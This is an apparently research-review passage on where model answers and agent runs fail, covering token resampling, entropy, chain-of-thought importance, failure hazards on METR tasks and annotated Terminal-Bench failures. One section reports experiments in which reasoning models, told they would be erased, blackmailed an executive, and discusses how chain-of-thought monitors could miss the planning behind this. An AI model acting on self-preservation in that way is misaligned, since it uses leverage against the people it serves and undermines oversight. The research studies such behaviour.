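In *Forking Paths in Neural Text Generation*, Bigelow, Holtzman and colleagues (2024) resampled at every token of a model's answer. They used GPT-3.5, an older OpenAI model, on about 30 questions from each of seven tasks. For each question, the model first wrote one answer by always taking its most probable token. At every position in this answer, they listed up to ten possible tokens with a probability of at least 5% and sampled 30 continuations from each. A second model, Google's Gemini Flash, picked out the final answer in each continuation. This gave them the probability of each final answer at every position.

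To find sudden changes, they reduced the probabilities at each position to a single number, their distance from the probabilities at the start. They then fitted a change-point model, which treats the resulting curve as a series of straight segments and estimates the number and location of the breaks. The table shows how often the change-point model found at least one break with 90% confidence.

| Task | Answers with at least one change point |
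|---|---|
| Tracking whether a coin is heads up | 0% |
| Joining the last letters of four names | 63% |
| Algebra word problems, multiple choice (AQuA) | 30% |
| School maths word problems (GSM8k) | 27% |
| Exam questions from many subjects (MMLU) | 43% |
| Questions that combine several facts (HotpotQA) | 32% |
| Completing a short story | 7% |

In one HotpotQA question, the model had to identify an American actress from her date of birth. Up to token 34, its most likely final answer was the correct one, Robin Tunney. It then wrote "Mia", and nearly all continuations from there gave the actress Mia Sara as the answer. Other forks were harder to anticipate, such as two in a word problem about electricity use that fell on opening brackets around details the answer didn't need.

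On average over the seven tasks, about 29% of answers had a detectable fork. Many of these answers, especially in the letter-joining task, had one near the end, where the model first wrote down its result. Such a fork may not mark an error, because if the answer is still uncertain after all the reasoning, stating one removes the uncertainty. The method also counts a switch from one wrong answer to another as a fork, although the prefix value doesn't change.

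Bigelow and colleagues found almost no correlation between a token's probability and the probability that it was a change point. The slight correlation was positive, and many of the clearest forks were tokens the model had been likely to write. Similarly, most of the improbable tokens in the GPT-4o example were harmless.

A change-point model can detect only changes along the answer that the language model actually wrote, so Bigelow and colleagues also added up, at each position, the probabilities of all the alternative tokens that would have greatly changed the distribution of final answers. They used these sums to calculate the chance that the model would complete the answer without choosing such a token. The average chance was between 0.13 and 0.33, depending on the task, and was only 0.20 even for the coin task, which had no change points. These figures probably exaggerate the danger,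 because the calculation assumes that the model stays on the original text whenever it avoids a harmful token. In practice, it would soon depart from that text through some harmless difference in wording, which would change the later risks.

Across questions, the number of change points did not correlate with this survival figure. A model can produce an answer without sampling any of the many alternatives that could have changed it, so the points where answers did change are a poor guide to where they could have changed.

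The analysis used about a million tokens per answer, at a cost of around $2 per answer and $500 in total. Using 10 to 20 continuations instead of 30 gave almost the same estimated number of change points, so the experiment could have cost half as much.

### Does entropy select the same tokens?

Measuring entropy takes much less compute, since the model computes the probabilities of its next token anyway. In *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, Wang, Yu and colleagues (2025) measured it for more than a million tokens that the model Qwen3-8B wrote while solving competition maths problems. Over half of the tokens had an entropy below 0.01, meaning that the model was almost certain what to write. Only 20% had an entropy above 0.672, which is close to the 0.69 of an even choice between two tokens. Words such as "wait", "however" and "suppose" had the highest average entropy, while word endings and fragments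 of code or formulas had the lowest.

Wang and colleagues call high-entropy tokens forks. In one experiment, they changed the temperature separately for high-entropy and low-entropy tokens. Lowering it at the high-entropy tokens reduced accuracy much more than lowering it at the low-entropy ones. This is weak evidence that high-entropy tokens matter more, because a lower temperature can hardly affect low-entropy tokens, which the model was going to write anyway.

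They then trained models by reinforcement learning with an automatic check of the final answer, but updated them only on the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy. An 8-billion-parameter model trained this way did about as well as one trained on all tokens. A 32-billion-parameter model did better than its all-token counterpart, by 7.7 points on the 2024 problems of AIME, an American maths competition, and by 11.0 points on the 2025 problems. Training on only the other 80% of tokens gave much worse results.

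These gains show that high-entropy tokens are useful places to train. Whether they decide the outcome is a separate matter, and Zhao, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *CreditFilter*, worked out how the two are related. They define the forking value of a position as the variance of the chance of success over the possible next tokens, weighted by their probabilities. Among the measures of critical states discussed earlier, this is the variance of Q with the agent's own probabilities as weights. It is the product of two factors:

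ν = C × κ, where C = 1 − Σₖ πₖ²

Here πₖ is the probability of token k, and C is the probability that two independent draws of the next token differ. κ is half the average squared difference in success between two draws that differ, so it measures how much the choice of token affects success. Zhao and colleagues prove that the forking value ν is at most C/2 and that C is at most the entropy. A position with very low entropy must therefore have a very low forking value, but one with high entropy may have a forking value of zero or higher.

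Three invented positions, each with two possible tokens, show what this means.

| Position | Token probabilities | Success after each token | Entropy | C | κ | Forking value | Drop if the worse token comes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Two synonyms | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.5, 0.5 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Two methods | 0.50, 0.50 | 0.6, 0.4 | 0.69 | 0.50 | 0.02 | 0.01 | 0.10 |
| A rare slip | 0.99, 0.01 | 1, 0 | 0.06 | 0.02 | 0.50 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

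Entropy is the same for the synonyms and the methods, and far lower for the rare slip. The forking value is the same for the methods and the slip, even though the slip does ten times as much damage when it happens.

Synonyms are also a practical problem. *Reasoning Pattern Matters* (2025) tested tokens by resampling. Its case study shows that entropy often marks a position as a fork even when the alternatives mean the same thing, such as "company" and "company's". *Beyond Entropy* (2026) likewise argues that high entropy mainly indicates uncertainty rather than a direction worth exploring.

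On average, though, tokens with higher entropy do have larger forking values. Zhao and colleagues ranked the tokens of each answer by entropy and estimated both factors for Qwen3-8B-Base. C roughly halved with every 11% step down the ranking in correct answers and every 16% step in wrong ones. κ was almost the same throughout the ranking, except in the top 0.25% of tokens, where it was about six times as high. Most high-entropy tokens therefore have a higher forking value because the model is more likely to vary there, not because the variation does more harm.

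A model left to itself will mostly go wrong where its entropy is high. But if an outsider tampered with the answer by forcing the model to write one of its less likely tokens, entropy would be little help in predicting where the damage would be greatest, because κ hardly depends on entropy. The estimates cover only alternatives that the model might have written by itself, so text it would never produce could have different effects.

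Zhao and colleagues also prove that the forking values along an answer add up, on average, to V(1 − V), where V is the chance of success at the start. The total is 0.25 for a question that the model answers correctly half the time, 0.16 at a success rate of 20% or 80%, and less than 0.05 at 95%. This explains why Abdin and colleagues found few pivotal tokens in very easy and very hard questions. Easy questions can still have dangerous tokens, but the model rarely chooses them.

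Other work shows where training changes a model. *What Broke & Why* (2026) examined 2,048 tokens from maths answers and found a rank correlation of 0.95 between a token's entropy and how much reinforcement learning had changed its probabilities. The top 10% of tokens by entropy accounted for 70% of the total change. *Sparse but Critical* (2026) also found large changes in only a small fraction of positions. Neither finding establishes that those tokens decide answers. Reinforcement learning compares the results of different choices, so it gets little signal at positions where the model always makes the same choice.

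One experiment suggests that words like "wait" matter less than they seem to. Jiang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Cornerstones or Stumbling Blocks?*, trained a small model to imitate a larger one and looked for the tokens on which the two kept disagreeing. These made up about 18% of a typical answer and were mostly formatting marks, digits and connecting words such as "So" and "Wait". Removing them had a negligible effect on the small model's reasoning. This doesn't directly contradict Wang and colleagues, because the two groups selected tokens differently. A model that can't write "Wait" may also express the same doubt in other words. Still, a token's appearance at a turning point doesn't prove that the turn depended on it.

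So the two methods select some of the same tokens, but not all. Measuring entropy takes little compute and can exclude positions where the model almost never varies, but resampling is needed to find which of the remaining choices affect the outcome.

### Refusals and the first tokens of a reply

The first few tokens of a reply once seemed to matter most to whether a model refused a harmful request. In *Safety Alignment Should Be Made More Than Just a Few Tokens Deep* (2024), Qi, Panda and colleagues compared chat models with their versions from before safety training. On harmful requests, the two differed mainly in the first few tokens of their replies. Safety training had mostly taught the models how to begin their replies, since even a model without it would usually go on to refuse if its reply began with the words of a refusal.

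Developers have since tried to make refusals depend less on the opening. Qi and colleagues trained a model on replies that turn back to a refusal partway through, which made its refusals more robust. Developers also trained later reasoning models to check a request against written safety rules before replying, so that the decision draws on a longer stretch of text. The 2024 finding describes the chat models of that time, and current models may not decide at the same point.

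### Planning sentences and calculating sentences

A single decision may be spread over several tokens. *Difficulty-Adaptive Tree-Structured Policy Optimization for Expanding Reasoning Coverage in RLVR* (2026) reports that high-entropy tokens cluster in short stretches of an answer, so a list of the most uncertain tokens may include the same decision several times. Sentences are a more natural unit for reasoning models, which write out a long chain of thought before they answer.

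In *Thought Anchors*, Bogdan, Macar and colleagues (2025) resampled chains of thought at the start of each sentence. They used DeepSeek R1-Distill Qwen-14B and ten hard maths questions that the model solved between 25% and 75% of the time. For each question they took one correct and one incorrect answer, which gave 20 chains of thought averaging 144 sentences. At each sentence they compared 100 continuations that kept the sentence with 100 that replaced it. Even one set of 100 per sentence comes to nearly 290,000 continuations.

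They measure a sentence's importance by the KL divergence between the final answers in the two sets, which is zero if the two probability distributions are identical and grows as they differ more. The model often replaces a sentence with a paraphrase, which can't show whether the original mattered. They therefore count only replacements with a clearly different meaning, which they identify with a program that compares sentences numerically.

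Sentences that made a plan or expressed uncertainty, including those that backtracked from an earlier step, had larger effects than sentences that carried out calculations or recalled facts. Calculations were the most common type, at a third of all sentences. The researchers repeated the experiment with an 8-billion-parameter model on the same ten questions and found the same pattern.

An older method gave a different ranking. It interrupts the model after each sentence and makes it answer immediately. It ranks calculations as most important because the model's answer changes when it obtains a result. But once a model has chosen a plan, the calculation that follows may be almost inevitable. Resampling attributes the effect to the plan, since a resampled calculation usually gives the same result.

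One of the ten questions asks how many binary digits the base-16 number 66666 has. The model first reasoned that each of the five digits corresponds to four binary digits, which gives 20. The correct answer is 19, because the first 6 is 110 in binary and needs only three digits. The chance of success declined from sentence 6 to sentence 12, then rose sharply at sentence 13, where the model decided to convert the number to decimal first. Demanding an immediate answer did not detect this rise, because the model had not yet calculated anything at sentence 13.

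The researchers also checked the results by blocking the model's attention to one sentence at a time and measuring how much this changed its predictions for later sentences. The results agreed with those from resampling in 19 of the 20 chains of thought, but only weakly, with an average correlation of 0.20. The two methods measure partly different things, because blocking attention removes only a sentence's direct influence, whereas resampling includes everything that follows from it.

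A planning sentence can have a high importance score without making the answer worse, because it may correct the answer, as sentence 13 did, or replace one wrong answer with another. The estimates are also unreliable where the model nearly always writes the same thing, because few of the replacements differ in meaning. If the model gets a calculation wrong once in a thousand attempts, the error might be disastrous, but 100 continuations would probably not include it.

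### Ideas that come back after removal

After a sentence is resampled, a reasoning model may express the original idea again three sentences later. The replacement will then seem to have no effect, even if the idea decides the answer. To address this, Macar, Bogdan and colleagues (2025), in *Thought Branches*, searched the new text for anything similar in meaning to the original sentence. If they found a match, they resampled from that point, repeating the process until the idea no longer appeared. The number of rounds is the idea's resilience. They then measured the idea's effect using only continuations in which it did not reappear.

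Macar and colleagues applied this to a scenario that Anthropic had designed to test for blackmail. The model plays an AI assistant at a fictional company and learns from emails that an executive plans to erase it that afternoon. Other emails reveal that he is having an affair. They used four reasoning models, including DeepSeek-R1 and the 235-billion-parameter Qwen3. For each model, they collected 20 chains of thought that had ended in blackmail and generated 100 continuations per sentence.

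Types of sentence differed in importance when they were removed repeatedly, although they all seemed about equally important after a single round of resampling. Sentences that formed a plan, such as deciding to email the executive about his affair, had the largest effects and were hard to remove. Statements about the model's own survival disappeared after one to four rounds and had almost no effect, with a KL divergence of 0.001 to 0.003. This is equivalent to a shift of about three percentage points in an evenly balanced choice.

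Removing a sentence such as "My primary goal is survival" rarely prevented the blackmail, though someone reading these chains of thought would naturally blame it. A monitor that looked only for such statements would miss the more influential sentences, in which the model searched for leverage and planned to use it. Macar and colleagues don't conclude that self-preservation plays no part. The model may tend to avoid being erased whether or not it writes this down, and resampling the text can't remove that tendency. Because every chain of thought they selected had ended in blackmail, the experiment also can't show what makes an otherwise harmless run turn towards it.

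They also tested whether added sentences could steer the models away from blackmail and from whistleblowing, in which a model reports someone's misconduct. The sentences expressed doubt, raised an ethical concern or suggested an alternative. Most had little effect when they were handwritten or came from other models or from the same model in a different context. The researchers then sampled candidate sentences from the model itself at the same point and picked one with the intended meaning. These sentences had much larger effects, and for some targets eliminated the harmful behaviour.

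Handwritten sentences often changed the text that immediately followed. In the blackmail scenario, the model's plan shifted after 65% of them, compared with 67% of the sentences the model generated itself at that point. The final outcomes differed more, which suggests that the models often abandoned the handwritten suggestion later. An experiment that checks only the next few lines could therefore overestimate how well an edit works.

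In maths problems the advantage was less clear. The model ignored handwritten sentences 9% of the time and its own sentences 32% of the time. This may be because an arithmetic correction makes sense wherever it comes from, while a moral objection in the middle of a scheme might not fit the surrounding text.

### Gradual influence

Resampling can also show that an answer has no decisive sentence. Macar and colleagues gave a 14-billion-parameter model multiple-choice questions with a hint that a professor favoured a particular wrong answer. They selected 40 questions on which the hint made the model choose that answer at least 10 percentage points more often. For each, they chose a chain of thought that reached the suggested answer without mentioning the hint.

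They then deleted the hint from the question, gave the model the first sentence of the chain of thought, and sampled 100 continuations. They repeated this with the first two sentences, the first three, and so on. The suggested answer usually became more frequent gradually as they included more sentences. If one sentence had been responsible, the frequency would have jumped when they included it. The hint had slightly biased many choices, including whether to reconsider. The model wrote "Wait" 30% less often when the question included the hint.

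A second study used a design that needed less compute to measure small influences. Qwen3-8B had to decide whether to interview a job applicant for a mid-level IT post. The researchers generated 500 chains of thought for each of eight CVs and each version of the applicant's name. They resampled only once from each sentence, then averaged over sentences with similar meanings. The largest effects were only a few percentage points. Sentences noting that the decision was only about an interview made a yes 7.5 points more likely for one CV, and sentences noting that the applicant was bilingual made it 5.9 points less likely for another.

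The name had four versions, suggesting a Black woman, a White woman, a Black man or a White man. The researchers compared the versions for a Black woman and a White man, and found that sentences favouring an interview tended to appear more often for the Black woman. Differences in which sentences appeared accounted for about 78% of the name's effect on the decision. Searching these chains of thought for pivotal tokens would probably have found little, even though the bias affected the decisions.

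### From a model's answer to an agent's run

None of these experiments gave the model any feedback from an environment. Even in the blackmail scenario, the model received all the emails in one prompt and wrote its response without seeing what happened next. In a maths answer, an early mistake persists until the model corrects it. A coding agent that makes a similar mistake may get a failing test result a minute later, so the mistake could lower its prefix value much less. Mistakes can also do more harm in an environment, because an agent can't recall a sent email the way a model can contradict its previous sentence.

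No text from outsiders arrived partway through an answer in these experiments, so they don't measure an agent's exposure or susceptibility to planted instructions. Inserting a sentence into a model's reasoning is a poor substitute for such text, because an agent may treat its own earlier reasoning very differently from the contents of a web page.

Resampling an agent is also harder because the experimenter has to restore the files, databases and web pages to their earlier state before every continuation. Some researchers have done this for whole agent runs. The models above also date from 2025 or earlier, and most of the detailed results come from questions chosen because the model was unsure of them.

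The importance of a token or sentence within a model's text also may not carry over to the steps of a run. One step may contain thousands of tokens of reasoning, but the environment receives only the action at the end. Two continuations can follow different plans and still end in the same command, while one changed character in a file path can make the agent delete the wrong directory, even if the reasoning before it was identical.

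## Success rates by task length, and whether the risk of failure stays constant

Resampling requires access to a run's intermediate steps. A simpler method is to count how often agents succeed at short and long tasks. The way success rates fall as tasks get longer gives some indication of when agents fail. If the risk of failure is the same in every minute of a task, no part of it deserves more supervision than another.

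Most of the data come from METR, a research non-profit. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) describes how METR assembled 228 software tasks, measured or estimated how long each takes a skilled person, and had AI agents attempt each one several times. An agent's 50% time horizon is how long a skilled person takes to do the tasks that the agent completes half the time.

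### A constant hazard

The hazard is the probability of failing at a given moment, given no failure so far. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that each agent has a constant hazard for every minute that a human would need. Its success rate then falls like the number of atoms in a radioactive sample:

S(t) = 2^(−t/h)

Here S(t) is the success rate on tasks that take a human t minutes, and h is the agent's 50% horizon. To find the 80% horizon, set S(t) to 0.8 and take logarithms to base 2:

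t = h × log₂(1/0.8) = 0.322h

If the risk of failure stays constant, an agent should succeed 80% of the time on tasks about a third as long as those it completes half the time. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, the best agent in the data Ord used, had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, so its predicted 80% horizon was 19 minutes. METR's estimate was 15 minutes, which Ord considers within the margin of error.

Ord suggests that a long task is a chain of subtasks and that failing any of them fails the whole task. Even small risks add up quickly in such a chain. *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (2026) calculates that an agent with a 99% chance of success at each step has less than a 50% chance of getting 69 steps in a row right. Ord's explanation implies that agents rarely recover from their mistakes.

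If the risk of failure per minute is constant, it doesn't matter which part of a task a supervisor watches. Suppose an agent has a 50% chance of completing a 60-minute task, and a supervisor can prevent every failure during ten of those minutes. That leaves 50 minutes of risk, so the chance of success rises to 2^(−50/60), or 56%, whichever ten minutes the supervisor chooses. An agent in the last ten minutes has more prefix value to lose than one that is just starting, but fewer runs get that far, and the two effects cancel exactly.

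### The case for a falling hazard

Ord noticed that people did not fit the constant-hazard model. In METR's data, they succeeded about half the time at tasks of an hour and a half. A constant hazard would give a success rate of about 6% at 12 hours, but the actual rate was above 20%. People may be better than agents at correcting mistakes, or the curve may combine results from people with different abilities.

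In January 2026 Hamilton (2026) fitted METR's data with a Weibull curve, a standard model in the study of survival times that lets the hazard change. In terms of the 50% horizon, it is:

S(t) = 2^(−(t/h)^k)

If the shape parameter k is 1, this is Ord's formula. The hazard falls as the task goes on if k is below 1 and rises if k is above 1. Doubling the elapsed time multiplies the hazard by 2^(k−1).

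Hamilton found that k was below 1 for every AI model and for humans. It was between 0.6 and 0.9 for the leading models and about 0.37 for humans. At 0.6 the hazard falls by 24% with each doubling of time, and at 0.37 it falls by 35%. Larger models had a lower hazard overall, but k showed no clear relation to size.

These results changed Ord's mind. In *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, from February 2026, he writes that agents probably don't have a constant hazard. The difference matters most for tasks much shorter or longer than the 50% horizon. An agent with a one-hour horizon would succeed on 6% of four-hour tasks if its hazard were constant, and on 20% if k were 0.6. But with k at 0.6, it would reach 99% reliability only on tasks of about 3 seconds, compared with 52 seconds under a constant hazard.

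If the risk of failure changed during a task, supervisors would also have a reason to monitor some parts more closely than others. The table uses the earlier example of a 60-minute task that an agent completes half the time.

| Hazard | Success if no failure can occur in the first ten minutes | Success if none can occur in the last ten |
|---|---|---|
| Constant (k = 1) | 56% | 56% |
| Falling (k = 0.6) | 63% | 54% |
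| Rising (k = 2) | 51% | 62% |

The evidence for the Weibull curve itself is weak. METR uses a logistic curve, and Hamilton found that the Weibull fit better for seven models and the logistic for seven others. In a research note, METR (2026) compared how well several curves predicted results on tasks left out of the fit, and these two did about equally well. But their estimates differ greatly at high reliability. Ord points out that the 99% horizon is about 20 times as long with the logistic curve as with the Weibull.

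### How a mixture of tasks imitates a falling hazard

Whichever curve fits best, it is an average over many tasks, which creates a more basic problem. In an invented example, half the tasks are easy for an agent, and it has a 90% chance of getting through each hour of work on them. The other half are hard, and its chance is only 10% an hour. The risk of failure per hour is constant within each task.

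| | Easy tasks | Hard tasks | All tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success after one hour | 0.90 | 0.10 | 0.50 |
| Success after two hours | 0.81 | 0.01 | 0.41 |
| Share of surviving runs lost in the second hour | 10% | 90% | 18% |

Across all tasks, the agent fails in half of its runs during the first hour but in only 18% of the remaining runs during the second. The failure rate drops because most runs on hard tasks have already failed and nine out of ten surviving runs are on easy tasks, not because the agent becomes more reliable as it works.

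Ord mentioned this possibility in a 2025 footnote, and Zhao (2026) worked out how serious it is in *Within-task hazards of AI agents*. He assumes that all tasks have the same shape k and that each task's hazard is multiplied by its difficulty, which has the same distribution for short and long tasks. In this model, a combined curve with a shape of 0.6 can come from tasks that share any shape of 0.6 or more. Hamilton's fits could therefore come from falling, constant or rising hazards, and more data of the same kind would not show which. When Zhao simulated tasks of varying difficulty with a constant hazard within each task, the fitted Weibull shape was 0.53.

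Nguyen and Fithian estimated how hard each task was for AI agents. Difficulty rose steadily with the time humans need for a task, except between 2 and 30 minutes, where it hardly increased. A survival curve fitted to these data would suggest that agents face little extra risk of failure between the second minute and the thirtieth, but difficulty may have stayed flat only because the 30-minute tasks METR chose happen to be easy for AI agents.

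### Two runs of the same task

Zhao's solution uses the repeated attempts METR's agents made at each task. In the invented example, the probability that two separate runs of a one-hour task both succeed is 0.81 for an easy task and 0.01 for a hard one. The average is 0.41, the same as the success rate of a single run on two-hour tasks, because with a constant hazard, two one-hour runs carry the same total risk as one two-hour run, whatever the mixture of tasks.

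If the hazard rises within a task, the second hour of a long run is riskier than the first, so a two-hour run succeeds less often than two one-hour runs both succeed. A single run has to be shorter than two hours to match the pair's success rate. In Zhao's model, the matching length is 2^(1/k) times the length of each run in the pair. This factor is 2 for a constant hazard, 3.2 if k is 0.6 and 1.4 if k is 2. Comparing the success rate of single runs with that of pairs therefore gives an estimate of k.

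Zhao applied this to two public releases of METR's data. No model showed a statistically clear fall in its hazard. For many of the strongest models, those with 50% horizons of at least 100 minutes, the results suggested that the hazard rose. The table shows how many of these strongest models had a 95% interval for k entirely above 1. For Claude Opus 4.6, the chance of two runs both succeeding matched the chance of one run succeeding on a task only about 1.45 times as long.

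| Runs used | Older release | Newer release |
|---|---|---|
| All pairs of runs | 5 of 5 | 9 of 10 |
| Only pairs from different batches | 5 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
| All pairs, but only tasks on which METR timed people | 3 of 5 | 0 of 10 |

The second row compares only runs from different batches, which leaves fewer models to test but prevents shared server problems from distorting the result. If a server problem affected two runs that METR launched together, their outcomes would agree more often than task difficulty alone explains, and the hazard would wrongly appear to rise.

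The last row is harder to dismiss. METR could not obtain valid human times for 29% of the tasks in the newer release and used an expert's estimate instead. According to METR's note, about 80% of such estimates are within a factor of four of the true time. When Zhao left these tasks out, the evidence for a rising hazard in the newer release was no longer statistically clear. He could not tell whether this was due to errors in the estimates or because the remaining tasks are of a different kind.

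Some of the assumptions are impossible to check with METR's data. These include that separate runs of a task are independent and that long tasks contain the same mix of difficulties as short ones. The most important is that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task that continues for another hour. METR never observed the same task at two lengths. Without this assumption, the results might mean only that tasks become harder for agents faster than they become longer for people, which is compatible with any pattern of risk within a run. Zhao suggests building each task in several lengths, with the shorter versions as the beginning of the longer ones.

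Even then, these curves would measure progress in human time. In a post on the limitations of its method, METR (2026) stresses that a time horizon is the amount of human work an agent can replace, not how long the agent can work alone. An agent might take one step to write code that would take a person an hour, then 50 steps to fix a setting that a person would correct in two minutes. A supervisor who knew that the hazard rose in the second hour of human time still wouldn't know which of the agent's steps to inspect.

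### Scoring every step of one long task

Researchers can avoid both the mixture of tasks and the reliance on human time by giving a model one long task with equally hard steps and scoring each step. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a dictionary that paired common five-letter words with whole numbers between −99 and 99. At each step, the model received one word and had to add its number to a running total. A step counted as correct if the model added the right number to its own previous total, so an earlier mistake didn't make later steps count as wrong.

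All but the smallest models got the first step right almost every time. Yet even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, had made a mistake by step 15 in more than half of its runs. If the risk of error were constant, it would have to be about 4.5% per step to produce that result, far above the rate at the first step. Accuracy measured at each step did fall as the runs went on.

The two likely causes were that the model's context was getting longer and that it contained more and more of the model's own mistakes. To separate them, Sinha and colleagues replaced the model's earlier answers with invented ones and varied the share that were wrong. When all the earlier answers were correct, accuracy at step 100 was still lower than at the start, so length did some harm. Accuracy fell further as they inserted more wrong answers, an effect they call self-conditioning.

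Larger models handled long tasks better. Three models with more than 200 billion parameters, including DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at step 100 when their history was correct, but wrong answers in the history still made them less accurate. This is good evidence that errors caused further errors in these models. The experimenters chose the errors, so the drop in accuracy can't be a side effect of harder tasks producing more mistakes both early and late.

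Self-conditioning disappeared when Qwen3 models reasoned before each answer. Their accuracy at step 100 stayed the same even when every earlier answer was wrong, apparently because they worked out each new step without referring to their earlier answers. Most agents now use models that reason before acting, so this simple kind of self-conditioning may no longer be a major problem.

Reasoning may not protect against every kind of earlier mistake, though. A failed attempt at a problem gives a model much more to imitate than a wrong total does. *Contextual Drag* (Cheng, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) tested 11 models on eight reasoning tasks with failed attempts in their context. Performance dropped by 10–20%, and the models tended to repeat errors with a similar structure. Telling the models that the attempts were wrong didn't fully remove the effect.

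Other experiments also found that risk rises, but for different reasons. Hou, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *A Quantitative Study of Sustained Focus in Large Language Models*, had models such as GPT-5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro repeat one operation many times without tools, for example replacing each letter in a string with the next one in the alphabet. They rejected a constant, independent error rate for all 19 combinations of model and task. Accuracy stayed high up to some length, between 7 and 344 operations, and then collapsed. However, they scored only whole answers. A model might make more errors throughout a long string, including at its beginning, and accuracy would then collapse in the same way even if risk didn't rise from one step to the next.

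*Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability* (Serval, 2026) scored separate parts of each step. Qwen3-8B, with reasoning switched off, processed a series of records in 20 runs of 400 steps each. It had to number each record, add two integers, and say whether the record's code had appeared before.

- The numbering was correct in all 8,000 steps.
- Errors in processing the current record, such as adding the integers, stayed between about 0.4% and 0.5% per step.
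- The hazard for recognising repeated codes rose from 0.19% per step before step 200 to 1.1% after it.

Late in a run, the model was no worse at recognising codes from 5 or 40 steps earlier. The additional errors came from codes that had appeared 150 or 300 steps earlier, which can happen only late in a run, and from new codes that the model mistook for old ones. The hazard rose because telling old codes from new ones had become harder. It still rose when Serval counted only steps with no earlier errors, but that result is tentative because it rests on five late errors.

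Serval also added 10 to one of the model's record numbers. In all 20 runs, the numbering was still off by 10 some 16 to 20 steps later. When he included the correct number with every later message, the model returned to it within two steps in all 20 runs. The model never got the numbering wrong by itself, but a single error from outside persisted when nothing corrected it. The numbering therefore had a low hazard but serious consequences if it failed, like the low-entropy tokens that a model almost never gets wrong.

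### From averages to a single run

Step-by-step scores from more agent-like settings also have the problem of mixtures. *Evaluation of Multi-Turn Consistency in LLM Agents* (Bogdanov, Manakina and Lung, 2026) modelled an experiment on the marshmallow test, in which a child can eat one marshmallow now or wait for two. At each of 20 steps, the agent could take a small reward, which ended the run, or wait for a larger one. Across 84,540 runs, agents took the small reward at the first step in 6.2% of runs and at any step in 17.6%, which made the first decision about ten times as risky as the average later one. But the figures combine eight models and many instructions, some of which told the agent to act as a child or to crave marshmallows, so the risk may have fallen after the first step because the runs most likely to fail had already ended.

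Sinha and colleagues also looked for self-conditioning in records of failed agent runs. They estimate that something similar occurred in about 20% of failures on GAIA, a test for general assistants, 33% on the shopping test WebShop and 48% on the household simulation ALFWorld. The errors were not randomly assigned, and *Dependable Long-Horizon LLM Agents* warns that a difficult task can cause both the first mistake and the later ones.

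Averaging across runs can also hide a single dangerous step in each run. Suppose that each run has ten steps, and that the agent fails half the time at one of them and never at the others. If the dangerous step is equally likely to be any of the ten, 5% of all runs will fail at each step, even though each run has only one step where failure is possible. A supervisor who always guards the same step will raise the success rate from 50% to 55%, while one who can recognise the dangerous step in each run will raise it to 100%.

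## Annotated records of failed agent runs

The most direct way to find out which step ruined a particular run is to read the transcript, since success rates can't show this. Several groups have had annotators read failed runs and mark the decisive error, the step the annotators hold responsible for the failure.

### Three moments in each failure

Zhao, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Failure as a Process*, annotated 1,794 runs on Terminal-Bench, a set of tasks that agents carry out by typing commands. The runs came from seven models, including GPT-5 and Claude Sonnet 4, each in three scaffolds. Automated tests checked the state of the computer at the end of each run, and 610 runs passed while 1,184 failed.

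Claude Opus 4.6 drafted labels for every failed run, and two people then read the whole run and decided the final labels. The labels mark the decisive error, the point of lock-in (after which the agent never got back on course), and the first visible sign of trouble, such as an error message.

| Moment in a failed run | Median step |
|---|---|
| Decisive error | 7 |
| Lock-in | about 12 |
| First visible sign | about 16 |
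| End of the run | 27 |

The median recovery window, from the decisive error to lock-in, was one step. This is shorter than the five steps between the median error step and the median lock-in step because the windows varied so much. In 39% of failed runs, the error and lock-in fell on the same step, while in 20% the agent had more than ten steps to recover.

In one run, GPT-5 had to build a website inside a git repository. At step 2 it ran a command to move into the repository's directory. The command failed without printing anything, and the agent assumed it had worked. By step 6 it had started building the site in the wrong place, which the annotators marked as lock-in. It kept writing pages and got no error messages. At step 23 it tried to save its work to the repository and found that it wasn't in one.

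This run may not have been lost at step 6, since copying the finished pages into the repository would seem to take only a command or two. Zhao and colleagues call such errors "empirically unrecoverable", meaning only that the annotators saw no recovery afterwards. Every failed run has a point after which no recovery occurs, even if the agent still had a fair chance at the time. In the invented time-zone repair, an annotator with one failed transcript would place lock-in no later than the rewriting of the wrong code, although the agent still had a prefix value of 0.18 at that point. Lock-in is therefore not the same as a point of no return, after which the probability of success stays near zero.

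The annotators also knew that the run had failed, which makes any earlier mistake look more harmful than it was. If an agent succeeds in 60 of 100 runs when it makes an unchecked assumption and in 70 of 100 when it checks first, the assumption accounts for only about ten of the 40 failures, but someone who reads those failures might blame it for all of them. To measure how much a suspected step lowers the success rate, researchers have to restart the agent from before and after that step.

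The median could fall at step 7 even if the first steps were no riskier than later ones. If each failed run had the same 9.4% chance of reaching its decisive error at every step, half of the errors would come by step 7, because each run can have only one decisive error. The mean would be step 10.6, close to the actual mean of 11.9. Relative positions are also misleading, because they depend on how long agents keep working after lock-in. The decisive error came about a quarter of the way through a typical failed run partly because agents continued long after that point. If they had given up sooner, the same errors would have fallen proportionally later in their runs.

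### Causes and recoveries

The annotators put each decisive error into one of three groups. In 57.9% of failures, the agent had the information it needed but ignored, forgot or misread it. In 32.8% it lacked the knowledge or skill, and in 9.4% something outside its control was the main cause. The most common single cause, at 30.7%, was a false premise, an assumption the agent never checked. For example, a Gemini agent had to create a shared directory and got the message "sudo: not found". This meant that sudo, which runs commands with administrator rights, wasn't installed. The agent concluded that it lacked permission and built everything elsewhere.

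In 71% of the successful runs, the agent made at least one error and recovered from it, so a supervisor who stopped a run at its first error would often stop one that was going to succeed. Successful recoveries took a median of 5 steps, compared with 12 for failed recovery attempts.

Visible signs of error appeared in 74% of successful runs and 72% of failed ones. But the agent responded in time to at least one sign in 92% of successful runs and only 37% of failed ones. Zhao and colleagues infer that recovery depends more on using the signs than on getting them. The comparison favors successful runs, though, because they have no lock-in and the agent has until the end to respond. In the typical failed run, the first sign came after lock-in, when a response no longer counted.

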